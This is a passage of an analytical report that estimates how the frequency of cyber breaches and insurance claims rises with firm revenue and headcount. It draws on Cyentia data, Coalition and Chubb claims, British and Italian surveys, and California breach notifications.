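The 2025 study charts the number of incidents in each revenue band relative to Dun & Bradstreet's count of firms in that band. The comparison isn't limited to past victims, and it includes repeat incidents, so no conversion from probabilities is needed. Cyentia's text confirms which 2024 figures belong to the smallest and largest bands, and the table below assigns the remaining figures in order of size.

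| Annual revenue | Relative incidents, around 2009 | Relative incidents, 2024 | Approximate change in incidents per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | 0.24 | 0.53 | 15-fold |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9-fold |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 17 | 7.2 | 3-fold |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 110 | 32 | 2-fold |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 530 | 77 | none |
| More than $100 billion | 3,600 | 620 | little |

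Over the same three tenfold steps in revenue, the exponent was 0.84 around 2009 and 0.52 in 2024. A company with a thousand times the revenue of another had about 330 times as many recorded incidents around 2009 and about 37 times as many in 2024. An exponent from the earlier years would greatly overstate how steeply recorded incidents rise with revenue now.

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insight Study 2025* (2025), a web summary of the full study, reports a 620 times higher incident rate for the largest corporations, without specifying what it is higher than. The full study describes the figure as 620 times more incidents than there are companies in the band. That cannot be right, because Cyentia counts about 3,000 incidents a quarter, or 12,000 a year, and twenty companies with 620 incidents each would exceed that.

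The number makes sense if it is a band's share of incidents divided by its share of firms, a kind of ratio Wheatley and colleagues also used. On that reading, a company with revenue above $100 billion has 620 times as many recorded incidents as the average firm. Similarly, Cyentia found in 2020 that the Fortune 1000 were less than 0.08% of American firms but had 20% of the breaches, or 250 times their share of firms. Such multiples depend heavily on how many tiny firms are counted. Adding a million firms that never have incidents would lower the average and raise every multiple, but it would not change the ratio between two larger bands, or therefore the exponent.

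The multiples are also relative to an average that has risen. Total recorded incidents grew from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024. If the total number of firms stayed roughly the same, incidents per firm changed by the amounts in the table's last column. These rough figures suggest that the slope flattened because small firms' recorded incidents rose while those of the largest companies stayed about level.

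Cyentia's modelled probabilities fall for companies with revenue above $100 billion, but the study gives two sizes for the fall, 50% in the key findings and a third on a later page. It is also inconsistent about which smaller firms saw their probability more than double. These are firms with revenue below $1 billion in the key findings, but below $100 million on the later page.

These probabilities are calculated only from firms that have had an incident, so they can show whether incidents became more frequent but not how likely a typical firm is to have one. For a group of firms that each had exactly one incident in 17 years, the "annual probability" in a given year is the share of their incidents that happened that year. It must average 1 ÷ 17, or 5.9%, however safe the firms are. Cyentia's estimate for a typical firm rises from 2.5% to 9.3%, passing through 6.1% in the middle, as we would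 expect from such a group if its incidents became more frequent over time.

### Why did the slope flatten?

One explanation is that attackers turned to smaller firms. Cyentia suggests that criminals may have shifted to attacking many easy targets, and that small firms may have put more of their business online than they could defend. Some of its data fit this. Ransomware rose sharply after about 2019, and the exploitation of web applications became six times as common among incidents at smaller firms. An attacker can search the whole internet for vulnerable web applications, regardless of who owns them, so small firms can be worth attacking even if each one pays little.

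Better security at large companies is the other main possible explanation. If their recorded incidents per company stayed level while attacks in general multiplied, they may have been blocking more of them. Cyentia also found that the use of suppliers and other trusted outsiders as a way in doubled among incidents at large organisations. This might mean that attackers were looking for ways around stronger defences, or that large companies had taken on more suppliers. Cyentia admits that its data contain nothing on the causes and that these explanations are speculation. Telling them apart would require knowing how many attacks were attempted against firms of each size, but the database includes only successful ones.

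Evidence on security preparedness gives the second explanation some support. Baksy and colleagues, who called mid-size firms the most vulnerable, used scores from CyberCube, a company that rates firms' security for insurers and others. Exposure to attack rose with revenue in all eight sectors they examined. In most sectors, preparedness was fairly high among very small firms, lowest among firms with revenue between $1 million and $10 million, and highest among the largest. The researchers attribute the largest firms' high scores to large IT budgets and dedicated security teams.

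The firms labelled mid-size in the preparedness scores are smaller than any firm in Cyentia's 2022 table, which starts at $10 million. Preparedness rises with revenue across the whole range of that table, as we would expect if better security were holding the exponent below 1. But the scores date from March 2025 only, so we cannot use them to tell whether the gap in preparedness between large and small companies widened after 2009. They also come from a model, not from observed incidents. If CyberCube's model uses firm size to score security, some of the pattern results from that assumption.

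In Cyentia's 2020 study, firms with revenue of $1 million to $10 million were less than a sixth as likely to have a recorded incident as firms ten times larger, so the dip in preparedness does not produce a peak in recorded incidents. Either few attackers target these firms, or many of their incidents never reach a public record.

Changes in disclosure could have flattened the slope without any change in attacks. Cyentia thinks new disclosure laws help explain the rise in recorded incidents after 2008 and brought many minor data losses into the database. If these laws mostly revealed incidents at small firms that the press would otherwise have ignored, the recorded slope would fall. But to explain the whole drop from 0.84 to 0.52, the chance of an incident becoming public would have to have grown by a factor nine times as large for firms with revenue of $10 million to $100 million as for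 those with $10 billion to $100 billion. A factor twice as large would explain about a third of the drop.

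## What do insurers' claims and prices show?

An insurer knows every organisation it covers, including those that never have an incident, so it can divide claims by the actual number of policies, whereas Cyentia had to estimate its denominator. Insurers also learn of many incidents that never become public, because a policyholder has to report a loss to recover the money. Their usual measure is claims frequency, the number of claims per policy per year, which is already a rate and needs no conversion from a probability.

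Figures from the insurer Coalition and from Chubb's American business imply a size exponent on revenue of roughly 0.3 to 0.6, which is at or below the exponents from public breach records. However, Chubb's European claims hardly rise with revenue, and many claims at both insurers don't involve a break-in.

### Coalition's claims by revenue

Coalition sells cyber insurance to more than 100,000 organisations in five countries. In 2025 it received 1.21 claims per 100 policies from firms with revenue below $25 million and 5.72 from firms above $100 million, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) has earlier figures, including some for the band in between:

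| Annual revenue | Claims per 100 policies, 2022–2024 average | 2024 | 2025 | Share of claims, 2024 | Implied share of policyholders, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $25 million | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.21 | 64% | 89% |
| $25 million to $100 million | 3.87 | 3.99 | about 3 (estimate) | 20% | 7% |
| More than $100 million | 6.06 | 5.97 | 5.72 | 16% | 4% |

The last column is calculated from the others. In 2024, Coalition received 1.48 claims per 100 policies overall. Firms below $25 million made 64% of those claims, or 0.95 per 100 policies overall. Their own frequency was 1.07 claims per 100 policies, so they held about 89 of every 100 policies. The 2025 estimate for the middle band is the value that gives the overall frequency of 1.54 if the mix of policyholders stayed the same.

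Firms in the largest revenue band claimed 5.6 times as often as those in the smallest in 2024 and 4.7 times as often in 2025. To turn those ratios into exponents, we have to assume a typical revenue for each band, meaning the revenue of a firm whose claims frequency equals the band's average. If claims frequency rises less than proportionally with revenue, this typical revenue is lower than the band's average revenue, because a few very large firms raise average revenue more than they raise average claims frequency.

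| Assumed typical revenue, bottom band | Assumed typical revenue, top band | Exponent, 2024 | Exponent, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $200 million | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| $5 million | $250 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| $2 million | $500 million | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The $10 million in the first row is probably too high because very small firms greatly outnumber the others, so the lower two rows are more plausible. For the 2024 exponent to be 1, the typical firm in the top band would need to have only 5.6 times the revenue of the typical firm in the bottom band (for example, $112 million and $20 million), which is hard to believe.

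Claims frequency also rises more slowly as firms get larger. In 2024, it was 3.7 times as high in the middle revenue band as in the bottom one, but only 1.5 times as high in the top band as in the middle one. If typical revenues in the three bands are $5 million, $50 million and $250 million, the exponent falls from 0.57 between the bottom two bands to 0.25 between the top two. Cyentia's figures for all registered firms show a similar slowdown.

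Differences between industries seem too small to explain the gap in claims frequency between small and large firms. In 2024, claims frequency ranged from 1.02 per 100 policies in real estate to 2.60 in consumer staples, which include food and agriculture. Even if every small policyholder were in real estate and every large one in consumer staples, at those average rates large firms would claim about 2.5 times as often as small ones, less than half the observed ratio of 5.6.

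The effect of equipment is harder to separate from that of size. Coalition's *The State of Active Insurance* (2024) found that firms with a type of Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim, about the same as the ratio between the claim rates of the largest and smallest firms. Larger firms are more likely to own such equipment, so size may explain some of the firewall's apparent effect, and vice versa. A firm that grew without exposing more of these devices might therefore see its claims rise more slowly than the comparison between large and small firms suggests.

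### Chubb's claims in three regions

Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) separates companies with revenue above $1 billion, which Coalition includes in its top band. Chubb's American bands are below $100 million, $100 million to $1 billion, and above $1 billion. The exponents in this table compare the small and large bands. For the United States and Europe, they are based on assumed typical revenues of $10 million for the small band and $3 billion for the large band.

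| Region and year | Claims per 100 policies, small | Middle | Large | Large ÷ small | Approximate exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | 2.55 | 12.11 | 26.16 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| United States, 2022 | 1.19 | 5.72 | 8.91 | 7.5 | 0.35 |
| United States, 2024 | 1.21 | 6.02 | 15.16 | 12.5 | 0.44 |
| United States, 2025 | 1.39 | 5.22 | 9.95 | 7.2 | 0.35 |
| Europe and UK, 2024 | 0.85 | 1.98 | 2.31 | 2.7 | 0.18 |
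| Europe and UK, 2025 | 1.58 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Australia and New Zealand, 2025 | 0.29 | 1.34 | 14.22 | 49 | 0.63 |

In the American figures for 2025, claims per policy increase less than proportionally with company revenue. Every company in the top revenue band has at least ten times the revenue of every company in the bottom band, but the top band has only 7.2 times as many claims per policy. If claims per policy scale as a constant power of revenue, the exponent is at most about 0.85, whatever the typical revenue within each band.

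Between 2020 and 2022, American claims frequency fell by more than half in every band, which Chubb attributes to better security among its clients. The exponent stayed near 0.4 throughout, so an estimate of how claims rise with size may remain useful after the absolute rates are out of date.

Europe is the main exception. Chubb finds that small firms there make claims about as often as small American firms, but that larger firms make far fewer claims than larger American ones. It attributes this largely to the absence of lawsuits by third parties. In one American case, a company's website used a tracking pixel, a small piece of code that sends data about visitors to other companies. Law firms filed thousands of demands under a California wiretapping law, and the company settled for about $6.5 million, although there had been no break-in. If large companies attract more of these lawsuits,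 part of the American exponent reflects lawsuits rather than attacks.

That explanation does not fit Australia and New Zealand. Chubb also describes the legal environment there as relatively benign, but large companies claimed 49 times as often as small ones in 2025. Chubb uses different revenue bands there (below $10 million and above $500 million), and the exponent of 0.63 assumes typical revenues of $3 million and $1.5 billion. Large companies had at least 12 times as many claims per policy as small ones in every year from 2020 to 2025, so the gap is not due to one unusual year. Policies, customers and reporting habits probably differ between the regions, but Chubb does not publish enough about them to show which difference matters.

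The near-zero European exponent for 2025 also depends heavily on an 86% rise in claims frequency among small firms in a single year. If their frequency had stayed at its 2024 level, the exponent would have been about 0.13. Chubb's published size bands for Europe also differ. The 2026 report ends the small band at $10 million and starts the large band at $500 million, while Insurance Times (2026) gives about $100 million and $1 billion for the same frequencies. The exponent is below 0.2 in both years under either set of bands.

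### A claim is not the same as a breach

Most of Coalition's claims come from email fraud. In 2025, 31% were for business email compromise, in which a criminal gets into a mailbox, and 27% were for funds transfer fraud, in which a criminal tricks a firm into paying the wrong account. Only about half of the transfer frauds began with a compromised mailbox. In one case Coalition describes, a distributor sent a criminal $2.1 million that it owed its landlord. Investigators found that the criminal had faked an email without entering the distributor's systems.

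Some other claims begin on another organisation's machines. Breaches at suppliers and business partners accounted for about 6% of Coalition's claims in 2024. Attacks on two software companies, Change Healthcare and CDK Global, each led to claims from many policyholders, so these claims were not independent of one another.

Ransomware with data theft is closer to the theft of model weights, because the attacker has to get into a network and copy files out. Ransomware produced 0.32 claims per 100 policies in 2025, and Coalition (2026) found that 70% of these cases involved stolen data as well as encryption. Ransomware with data theft therefore produced about 0.22 claims per 100 policies, or one in seven of all claims. Coalition's 2025 report gives frequencies by revenue only for all types of claim combined, so the exponent for data theft could differ considerably from the overall one.

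Deductibles probably make the measured exponent too low. A deductible, or retention, is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays itself, and a firm has little reason to report an incident that costs less than its retention. The distributor's retention was $100,000, while that of a furniture manufacturer in another of Coalition's cases was $25,000. Large firms can afford higher retentions, so they probably leave a larger share of their incidents unreported. If large firms reported half of their incidents and small firms reported all of theirs, correcting for this would raise the 2024 exponent in the middle row of Coalition's table from 0.44 to 0.62.

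Excess policies could have a similar effect. A large company often buys a primary policy and then one or more excess policies, which pay only when a loss exceeds the cover beneath them. If an insurer includes excess policies in its count, the number of policies rises, but the excess policies produce claims only after severe incidents. This would lower the claims frequency of large companies most, since they are the main buyers of excess cover.

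Claim rates also depend on which firms are insured. Firms that expect trouble have more reason to buy cover, which would raise the rate, but insurers try to turn away or improve firms with poor security, which would lower it. Coalition counted 614 businesses that suffered ransomware attacks in 2024 after asking it for a quote and being warned of critical problems. They had neither fixed the problems nor bought the policy.

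Coalition also says that its policyholders make 73% fewer claims than the industry average, which it calculates from insurers' reports to American regulators. Part of that difference could be because its policyholders are small, since 89% of them have revenue below $25 million. But size is unlikely to explain all of it. The comparison uses 2023 data, when Coalition received about 1.6 claims per 100 policies, so the industry average must have been about 5.9 per 100. That is close to Coalition's own frequency for firms with revenue above $100 million, but the industry also insures smaller firms. Better security, stricter selection and different ways of counting claims could all contribute to the rest of the difference.

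Selection changes the exponent only if it affects small and large firms differently. If careful underwriting halved claims in every size band, the ratios between bands, and therefore the exponent, would stay the same. But small firms that buy cyber insurance may be less typical of their size than large firms that buy it. For example, a small online shop with thousands of customer accounts has more reason to buy a policy than a small building firm. If that pattern is common, insured small firms have more incidents than typical small firms, and the exponent is lower among policyholders than among all firms.

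Comparing claims with public records suggests that the public data are biased in the other direction. Chubb's American claims frequency in 2025 was about three times Cyentia's rate of recorded incidents for firms with revenue of $10 million to $100 million. It was 2.4 times as high for firms between $100 million and $1 billion, and 1.5 times for the largest companies, if we compare Chubb's top band with Cyentia's rate for $1 billion to $10 billion. We would expect this pattern if incidents at small firms become public less often, which would make the exponents from public records too high. The comparison is rough, because the years and bands do not match exactly and much email fraud would never appear in a breach database.

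### Why shares of claims cannot replace rates

NetDiligence, a company that compiles claims from insurers, has one of the larger collections. Its *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024 and attributes 98% of them to organisations with revenue below $2 billion. The study does not give the number of policies in each revenue group, so it cannot show how claims frequency changes with size, or that small organisations are more at risk.

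The missing number could change the answer completely. Organisations below $2 billion made 49 times as many claims as larger ones. The average revenue in the two groups was $108 million and $12.5 billion, a difference of about 116 times. If we use those averages as typical revenues, the same claims fit very different exponents:

| Insured organisations below $2 billion for each one above | Claims frequency of large organisations relative to smaller ones | Implied exponent |
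|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 102 | 1 |

The 98% is also less certain than it looks, because the NetDiligence study appears to count every organisation of unknown revenue as small. In a more detailed chart in the study, 41% of claims came from organisations with revenue below $50 million, 19% from those between $50 million and $300 million, 6% from those between $300 million and $2 billion, 2% from those between $2 billion and $10 billion, and 32% from those whose revenue is unknown. The first three groups add up to 66%, and adding the unknown group gives 98%.

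The shares would also depend on which insurers contribute claims. Resilience's average customer has annual revenue of $2.04 billion, according to the insurer's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), while most of Coalition's customers have less than $25 million. If a company like Resilience submitted more claims one year, the share from large organisations would rise even if nobody's risk had changed.

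### What insurers tie their prices to

Insurers must set prices for bigger customers before they have much experience of insuring them. They do this with an exposure measure, a quantity such as revenue or number of machines that represents how much there is to insure. Car insurers can charge by the car, but cyber insurance has no equally obvious unit because one policy may cover stolen data, damaged systems and lost sales.

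In *Exposure Measures for Pricing and Analyzing the Risks in Cyber Insurance*, Bean (2020) recommended different exposure measures for different parts of a policy. The Casualty Actuarial Society and the Society of Actuaries sponsored the work.

| Type of cover | Recommended exposure measure |
|---|---|
| Liability for breaches of privacy | Number of employees or number of customers, whichever is greater (or customer accounts, depending on the data) |
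| Liability for network security failures, and restoring damaged data | Endpoints (desktops, laptops, mobile devices and so on) or distinct user IDs, whichever is easier to count |
| Most other cover, such as lost income when a network fails | Revenue or sales |

Bean recommends endpoints as the measure for network security cover, but he did not test whether attacks rise in proportion to the number of machines. Reliable public data on losses were scarce, so he chose the measures by considering what kinds of loss each type of cover pays for. He also considered whether a measure was easy to calculate and audit, whether it would stay stable during the policy, and whether a customer could legally share it. A measure can do well on those criteria without being proportional to the number of incidents.

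Bean is willing to use either endpoints or user IDs, which also leaves open what causes the risk. In an office, the two may rise together because each new employee gets a laptop and an account, but a data centre can add a thousand servers without adding any employees. Pricing per machine would overcharge that data centre if risk comes mainly from people's accounts, and pricing per account would undercharge it if risk comes mainly from machines.

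Many insurers have used something simpler. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, reports surprising variation in the formulas insurers use to price cyber risk (abstract quoted in Schneier, *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, 2017). Many policies had a flat rate based on expected loss. Others took account of the customer's assets or revenue, its industry, the retention and the limit (the most the insurer will pay). The most sophisticated also used information about the customer's security.

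Insurers' prices can reveal little about breach frequency. For example, if an insurer charges every customer the same base price, the premium has a size exponent of 0 by design. The insurer may believe that size makes no difference, sell only to firms of similar size, or lack the data to vary its price by size.

### Why premiums rise faster than claims frequency

Even a price that accurately reflects risk would not show how often incidents happen. An insurer's expected payout on a policy is the claims frequency multiplied by the average cost of a claim. If both follow power laws in revenue, the expected payout does too, and its exponent is the sum of theirs. The premium also has to cover the insurer's expenses and profit.

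Chubb publishes both parts for its American customers, so we can calculate the expected cost of claims per policy, which is the part of the premium that depends on risk. For 2025, the figures are:

| Annual revenue | Claims per 100 policies | Average cost per claim | Cost of claims per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | 1.39 | $142,000 | $2,000 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 5.22 | $759,000 | $39,600 |
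| More than $1 billion | 9.95 | $4.43 million | $441,000 |

With the same typical revenues as before ($10 million and $3 billion), the exponent is 0.35 for claim frequency and 0.60 for the cost of each claim. These add up to about 0.95, so the cost per policy is almost proportional to revenue. The larger company makes about seven times as many claims as the smaller one, but estimating frequency from a price list with an exponent of 0.95 would give about 220 times as many.

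The split between frequency and cost is also unstable. In 2024, the exponent was 0.44 for frequency and 0.41 for cost, a total of 0.85. Between the two years, claims at the largest companies became about a third less frequent and twice as expensive. A premium that rose with revenue in the same way in both years would not have reflected this change. The cost of each claim also depends on how much cover the customer bought, because the insurer pays only up to the policy's limit.

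Comparing prices for different limits can separate some of these effects. An insurer that raises a limit from $1 million to $5 million takes on only the part of each loss between those amounts, so the extra premium is some evidence of how common very large losses are. In *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, Woods, Moore and Simpson used prices from the regulatory filings of 26 American insurers (6,828 prices, according to Woods). They tried many loss distributions, adjusting them repeatedly until the prices they implied came close to the real ones.

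This approach still can't separate the frequency of incidents from the insurer's markup. If the expected number of claims doubles, the expected payout doubles at every limit, and prices can double with it. Prices also double at every limit if the insurer charges twice as much for the same expected payout, to cover higher expenses or profit. If insurers add a larger margin for big companies because they have less experience with them, someone could mistake that caution for a higher rate of incidents.

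Insurers' own records could give a much more direct answer. An insurer knows each customer's revenue, industry, retention and number of claims, and sometimes the number of endpoints. A count regression of claims on the logarithm of revenue could estimate the exponent without assuming a typical firm in each band. Separate regressions could do this for email fraud, lawsuits and data theft. Adding endpoints to the regression could test whether more machines lead to more claims among firms with the same revenue.

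## Do organisations with more employees suffer more breaches, or only notice and report more?

Organisations with more employees seem both to suffer more breaches and to notice and report more of them. In official surveys that question a sample of firms directly, attacks of all kinds rise only slightly with the number of employees, with a size exponent of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Public breach notifications imply an exponent of at least 0.5. Part of the gap is probably because large firms have more trouble keeping their breaches quiet. Even the survey exponents may be too high if large firms notice a larger share of the attacks on them.

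Like an insurer's records, a random survey covers a known number of organisations, including those without breaches, and can include incidents that never become public. But it includes only incidents that respondents know about and are willing to admit.

### British firms by number of employees

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is the latest edition of a yearly survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. Between August and December 2025, interviewers asked a random sample of 2,112 businesses about cyber security breaches or attacks in the previous 12 months. The sample excluded sole traders and businesses with no IT or online presence. The "cyber crime" column below covers only attacks that meet the legal definition of cyber crime and the Home Office's counting rules. The last two columns convert each share P to a rate,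 −ln(1 − P).

| Employees | Businesses interviewed | Any breach or attack | Cyber crime | Rate, any breach or attack | Rate, cyber crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 1,154 | 42% | 17% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 10 to 49 | 507 | 46% | 24% | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 50 to 249 | 296 | 65% | 41% | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| 250 or more | 155 | 69% | 48% | 1.17 | 0.65 |

Suppose a typical business has 3 employees in the smallest band and 600 in the largest, a 200-fold difference. The share of businesses with any breach or attack rises only 1.6-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.09. This slightly understates the rise because shares cannot exceed 100%, and converting them to rates raises the exponent to 0.14. The exponent for cyber crime is 0.24 after the same conversion. If the typical large business had 1,500 employees, the exponents after conversion would be 0.12 for any breach or attack and 0.20 for cyber crime.

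Industry makes more difference than size. In information and communication, 63% of businesses had a breach or attack, compared with 31% in retail and wholesale. Converted to rates, these percentages differ by a factor of 2.7, while the rates for the largest and smallest businesses differ by a factor of 2.1.

### What counts as an attack

Much of the flatness comes from phishing. DSIT counts attempts that never got past a firm's defences, and its definition of phishing includes staff merely receiving a fraudulent email, which can easily happen at a business with three employees and one shared inbox. Phishing was the only kind of breach or attack experienced by 51% of the businesses that had any, and 93% of cyber crime victims had experienced a phishing crime.

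Other kinds of attack rise more steeply:

| Type of breach or attack | All businesses | 50 to 249 employees | 250 or more employees | Approximate exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 38% | 60% | 63% | 0.2 |
| Impersonation of the business or its staff | 12% | 38% | 47% | 0.3 |
| Viruses, spyware and other malware | 7% | 12% | 23% | 0.3 |
| Denial of service (flooding a website or service) | 3% | 5% | 9% | 0.2 |
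| Ransomware | 1% | 3% | 7% | 0.4 |
| Unauthorised access to files or networks by outsiders | 1% | not given | 3% | 0.2 |

These exponents compare the largest businesses with businesses of all sizes, and 5 employees is a reasonable typical size for the latter. According to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, 97% of British businesses have fewer than 50 employees.

The exponents for the rarer types are also the least certain. A published figure of 1% could be between 0.5% and 1.5% before rounding, which alone allows an exponent from 0.3 to 0.6 for ransomware and from 0.1 to 0.4 for unauthorised access by outsiders. Unauthorised access by outsiders is the closest of these types to the theft of model weights, but the 3% of large businesses that reported it is only about five out of 155.

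Incident rates depend heavily on which outcome is counted. The European Commission reported that 12% of EU enterprises had some problem from an ICT security incident in 2018, but only 1% reported a disclosure of confidential data. The most common problem was unavailable services, which could result from a software failure with no attacker involved. By 2023, the share with any such problem was 21.5%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU countries least affected by ICT security incidents* (2025). An exponent fitted to all incidents in a survey like this would mostly describe how outages scale with organisation size.

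The British shares also don't show how often each business was attacked. Of the businesses with any breach or attack, 29% had one at least weekly. Those businesses alone bring the average across all businesses to at least 6.5 a year, whereas converting the overall share of 43% to an annual rate gives only 0.56. The gap is so wide because some businesses have far more attacks than others. One large company told DSIT's interviewers that it blocks more than 1,000 phishing attempts a week. The exponent for the number of attempts could therefore be much higher than 0.14.

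### Correcting for attacks that firms miss or hide

An Italian survey that excluded harmless attempts also found a shallow rise, so counting phishing attempts cannot be the whole explanation. For *Cyber attacks*, Biancotti (2017) used the Bank of Italy's regular business surveys, which cover industrial and non-financial service firms with at least 20 employees. She asked 4,271 firms how many times an attack had hit them in the past year, counting only attacks that had some effect on their systems or data, however small or brief.

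She then tried to correct the answers for two problems. Small firms may lack the skill to notice an attack, while large firms are more likely to notice one but may prefer not to say so. Among firms with 500 or more employees, 25.9% gave no answer, compared with 7.6% of those with 20 to 49.

Biancotti used the answer to an unrelated question to identify firms that might have missed an attack. Some respondents had never heard of the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a proposed trade agreement that was often in the news at the time, and they also reported fewer attacks. She reasoned that people who rarely follow the news probably also know little about cyber threats. If such a respondent reported no attacks, she replaced the answer with a random draw, using a probability estimated from the remaining firms with similar characteristics.

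Among firms that answered the question, 31.6% of the smallest and 46.9% of the largest reported an attack. Assuming typical sizes of 30 and 1,200 employees, those shares give an exponent of 0.14. Correcting for missed attacks raised the smallest firms' share to 38.2% but left the largest firms' at about 47%, which cut the exponent to 0.07. If the correction is right, about half of the apparent effect of size came from large firms being better at noticing attacks.

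Biancotti's preferred estimate also counts every firm that gave no answer as having had an attack, which brings the exponent back up to 0.16. She argues that a firm that had not been attacked could have answered "no attacks". The largest firms were also more than five times as likely to skip this question as a neighbouring one about who handles their security. This is some evidence for her view, but the respondents were usually executives or administrative staff, and "I don't know" was part of the same answer option as refusing. An executive at a large company may well know who runs its security without knowing whether a virus got onto a laptop. Treating all the non-answers as attacks probably overcorrects, especially for large firms.

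Biancotti (2018), in *The Price of Cyber (In)Security*, repeated the exercise with 3,824 firms and attacks during 2016. This time, the corrections made the slope shallower overall:

| Employees | September 2015 to September 2016, reported | Corrected | 2016, reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 49 | 29.2% | 42.7% | 21.3% | 40.8% |
| 50 to 199 | 31.3% | 48.4% | 26.1% | 45.4% |
| 200 to 499 | 36.7% | 56.0% | 31.6% | 49.2% |
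| 500 or more | 34.8% | 62.8% | 34.4% | 51.3% |
| Approximate exponent | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The denominators of the reported shares in this table include firms that gave no answer, which is why the exponent in the first column is so low.

The 2018 study used a more direct sign of poor detection. It replaced the answers of firms that reported no attacks and had no defences beyond anti-virus software, which raised the estimated share of firms attacked by 6.6 percentage points among the smallest firms and 0.7 among the largest. Counting non-answers as attacks added more for the largest firms (8.2 points) than for the smallest (4.9). Some firms reported no attacks in 2016 but had reported two or more in the previous survey, which covered most of the same months. Correcting for this added a further 8 points for both groups. So many contradictions suggest that people forget attacks, or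 that different people answered each survey.

Biancotti warns against taking any single estimate at face value, because equally reasonable corrections put the overall share of firms attacked anywhere from a third to a half. Still, an exponent of about 0.1 to 0.2 fits both of her corrected results and the British figure for all attacks.

The Italian exponents probably understate how steeply the number of attacks rises with firm size, because large firms were more likely than average to suffer several. If the average large victim had twice as many attacks as the average small one, the exponent would rise by 0.19. The surveys also provide little information about stolen data. Among firms that reported an attack in 2016, 5% of technology firms said they had lost data, compared with 16% of other firms. Technology firms may protect their data better, but they also have more to lose by admitting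 a theft, and they may miss thefts by spies, who try to leave no trace.

### Public notifications in California

The effect of size looks far stronger in breach notifications. In *An Empirical Analysis of California Data Breaches*, Chen and Durumeric studied all 1,437 breaches reported to the state's Department of Justice between January 2012 and September 2018. They found the sizes of 83.4% of the victims on LinkedIn. Companies with more than 10,000 employees accounted for 30.3% of breaches, and companies with more than 1,000 for 52.3%. They concluded that the largest companies are the most likely to suffer a breach.

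That conclusion is almost certainly correct for reported breaches, but checking it requires the number of companies of each size, which the study doesn't have. British data give a rough bound. Since 97% of British businesses have fewer than 50 employees, at most 3% can have more than 1,000. If companies serving Californians have a similar mix of sizes, those with more than 1,000 employees reported at least 35 times as many breaches per company as the rest. Assuming the larger companies typically have 5,000 employees and the rest have 10, the exponent is at least 0.57. If only one company in 300 has more than 1,000 employees, which is more realistic, the exponent is about 0.9.

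Several features of the data push this figure up. Companies must send the state a copy of a breach notice only if it goes to more than 500 Californians, so a dentist with 400 patients can lose all their records without appearing in the data. Chen and Durumeric also suspect that small businesses often fail to report even when the law requires it, for example after an employee loses a laptop. American Express and Discover filed 7.7% of all the notices. They have to notify customers whenever card numbers turn up online, even if a thief took the numbers from a shop's payment terminal. A breach at a small business then appears in the data as a breach at a large company.

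Tiny businesses can make up a large share of ransomware cases even if each one is less likely to report an attack, because there are so many of them. In the California data, companies with ten or fewer employees, mostly doctors' offices, made up 40% of the ransomware cases. In the British survey, large businesses were about seven times as likely to report ransomware as businesses in general.

In *Is Bigger Safer?*, Alqahtani, Chen and colleagues at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, studied American breaches from 2005 to 2017 and found that larger and better-known organisations had a higher risk of being breached. Alqahtani and Chen (2021), in *Statistical analysis of relationships of US organisations' size, popularity, age and location*, then correlated breach frequency with revenue, number of employees, student enrolment and population served. Many of the correlations were statistically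 significant.

However, a correlation doesn't tell us the size exponent. Two of their three methods (Spearman's and Kendall's) use only the order of the organisations. If breaches always rose with size, both would give a correlation of 1 whether the exponent was 0.1 or 1. The finding about well-known organisations is also ambiguous. The researchers measured popularity by the number of Google search results, and a famous name may attract both attackers and journalists.

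### How detection and disclosure steepen the slope

Suppose that the true breach rate grows as the 0.4 power of the number of employees, and that larger firms have a higher chance both of noticing a breach and of seeing it become public:

| Employees | True breaches per year | Share noticed | Noticed breaches per year | Share of noticed breaches made public | Public breaches per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
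| 10 | 0.050 | 40% | 0.020 | 20% | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.126 | 60% | 0.075 | 35% | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.315 | 90% | 0.284 | 60% | 0.170 |

The largest firm has 6.3 times as many breaches as the smallest, but it notices 14 times as many and has 43 times as many become public. The exponent is 0.40 for true breaches, 0.58 for noticed ones and 0.81 for public ones. Each stage adds to the exponent, here 0.18 for noticing and 0.24 for becoming public.

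The percentages in the table are invented, but large firms do watch their systems more closely. DSIT found that 91% of large businesses use security-monitoring tools or monitor what users do, compared with 48% of all businesses. If the chance of noticing an attack rose in the same proportion, that alone would add 0.13 to the exponent, nearly all of the British survey's 0.14 for all attacks. This probably overstates the effect, since people can spot a crude phishing email without monitoring tools. For quiet intrusions, however, the difference in detection could be even greater than the difference in monitoring.

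Large firms are also better prepared to report what they find. In the British survey, 76% of large businesses had a formal plan for responding to incidents, compared with 21% of those with fewer than ten employees. Only 40% of businesses that had a breach or attack told anyone outside the company about their most disruptive one. A large company is more likely to have lawyers who know its legal duties, and customers and reporters are more likely to ask why its website is down.

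Reluctance to disclose breaches biases confidential surveys and public records in opposite directions. Large firms can decline to answer a survey, which makes the measured slope of breach frequency against firm size too shallow. Public records make the slope too steep, because a large firm can't easily hide a breach that affects a million customers, while a small firm can often keep its breaches out of the record.

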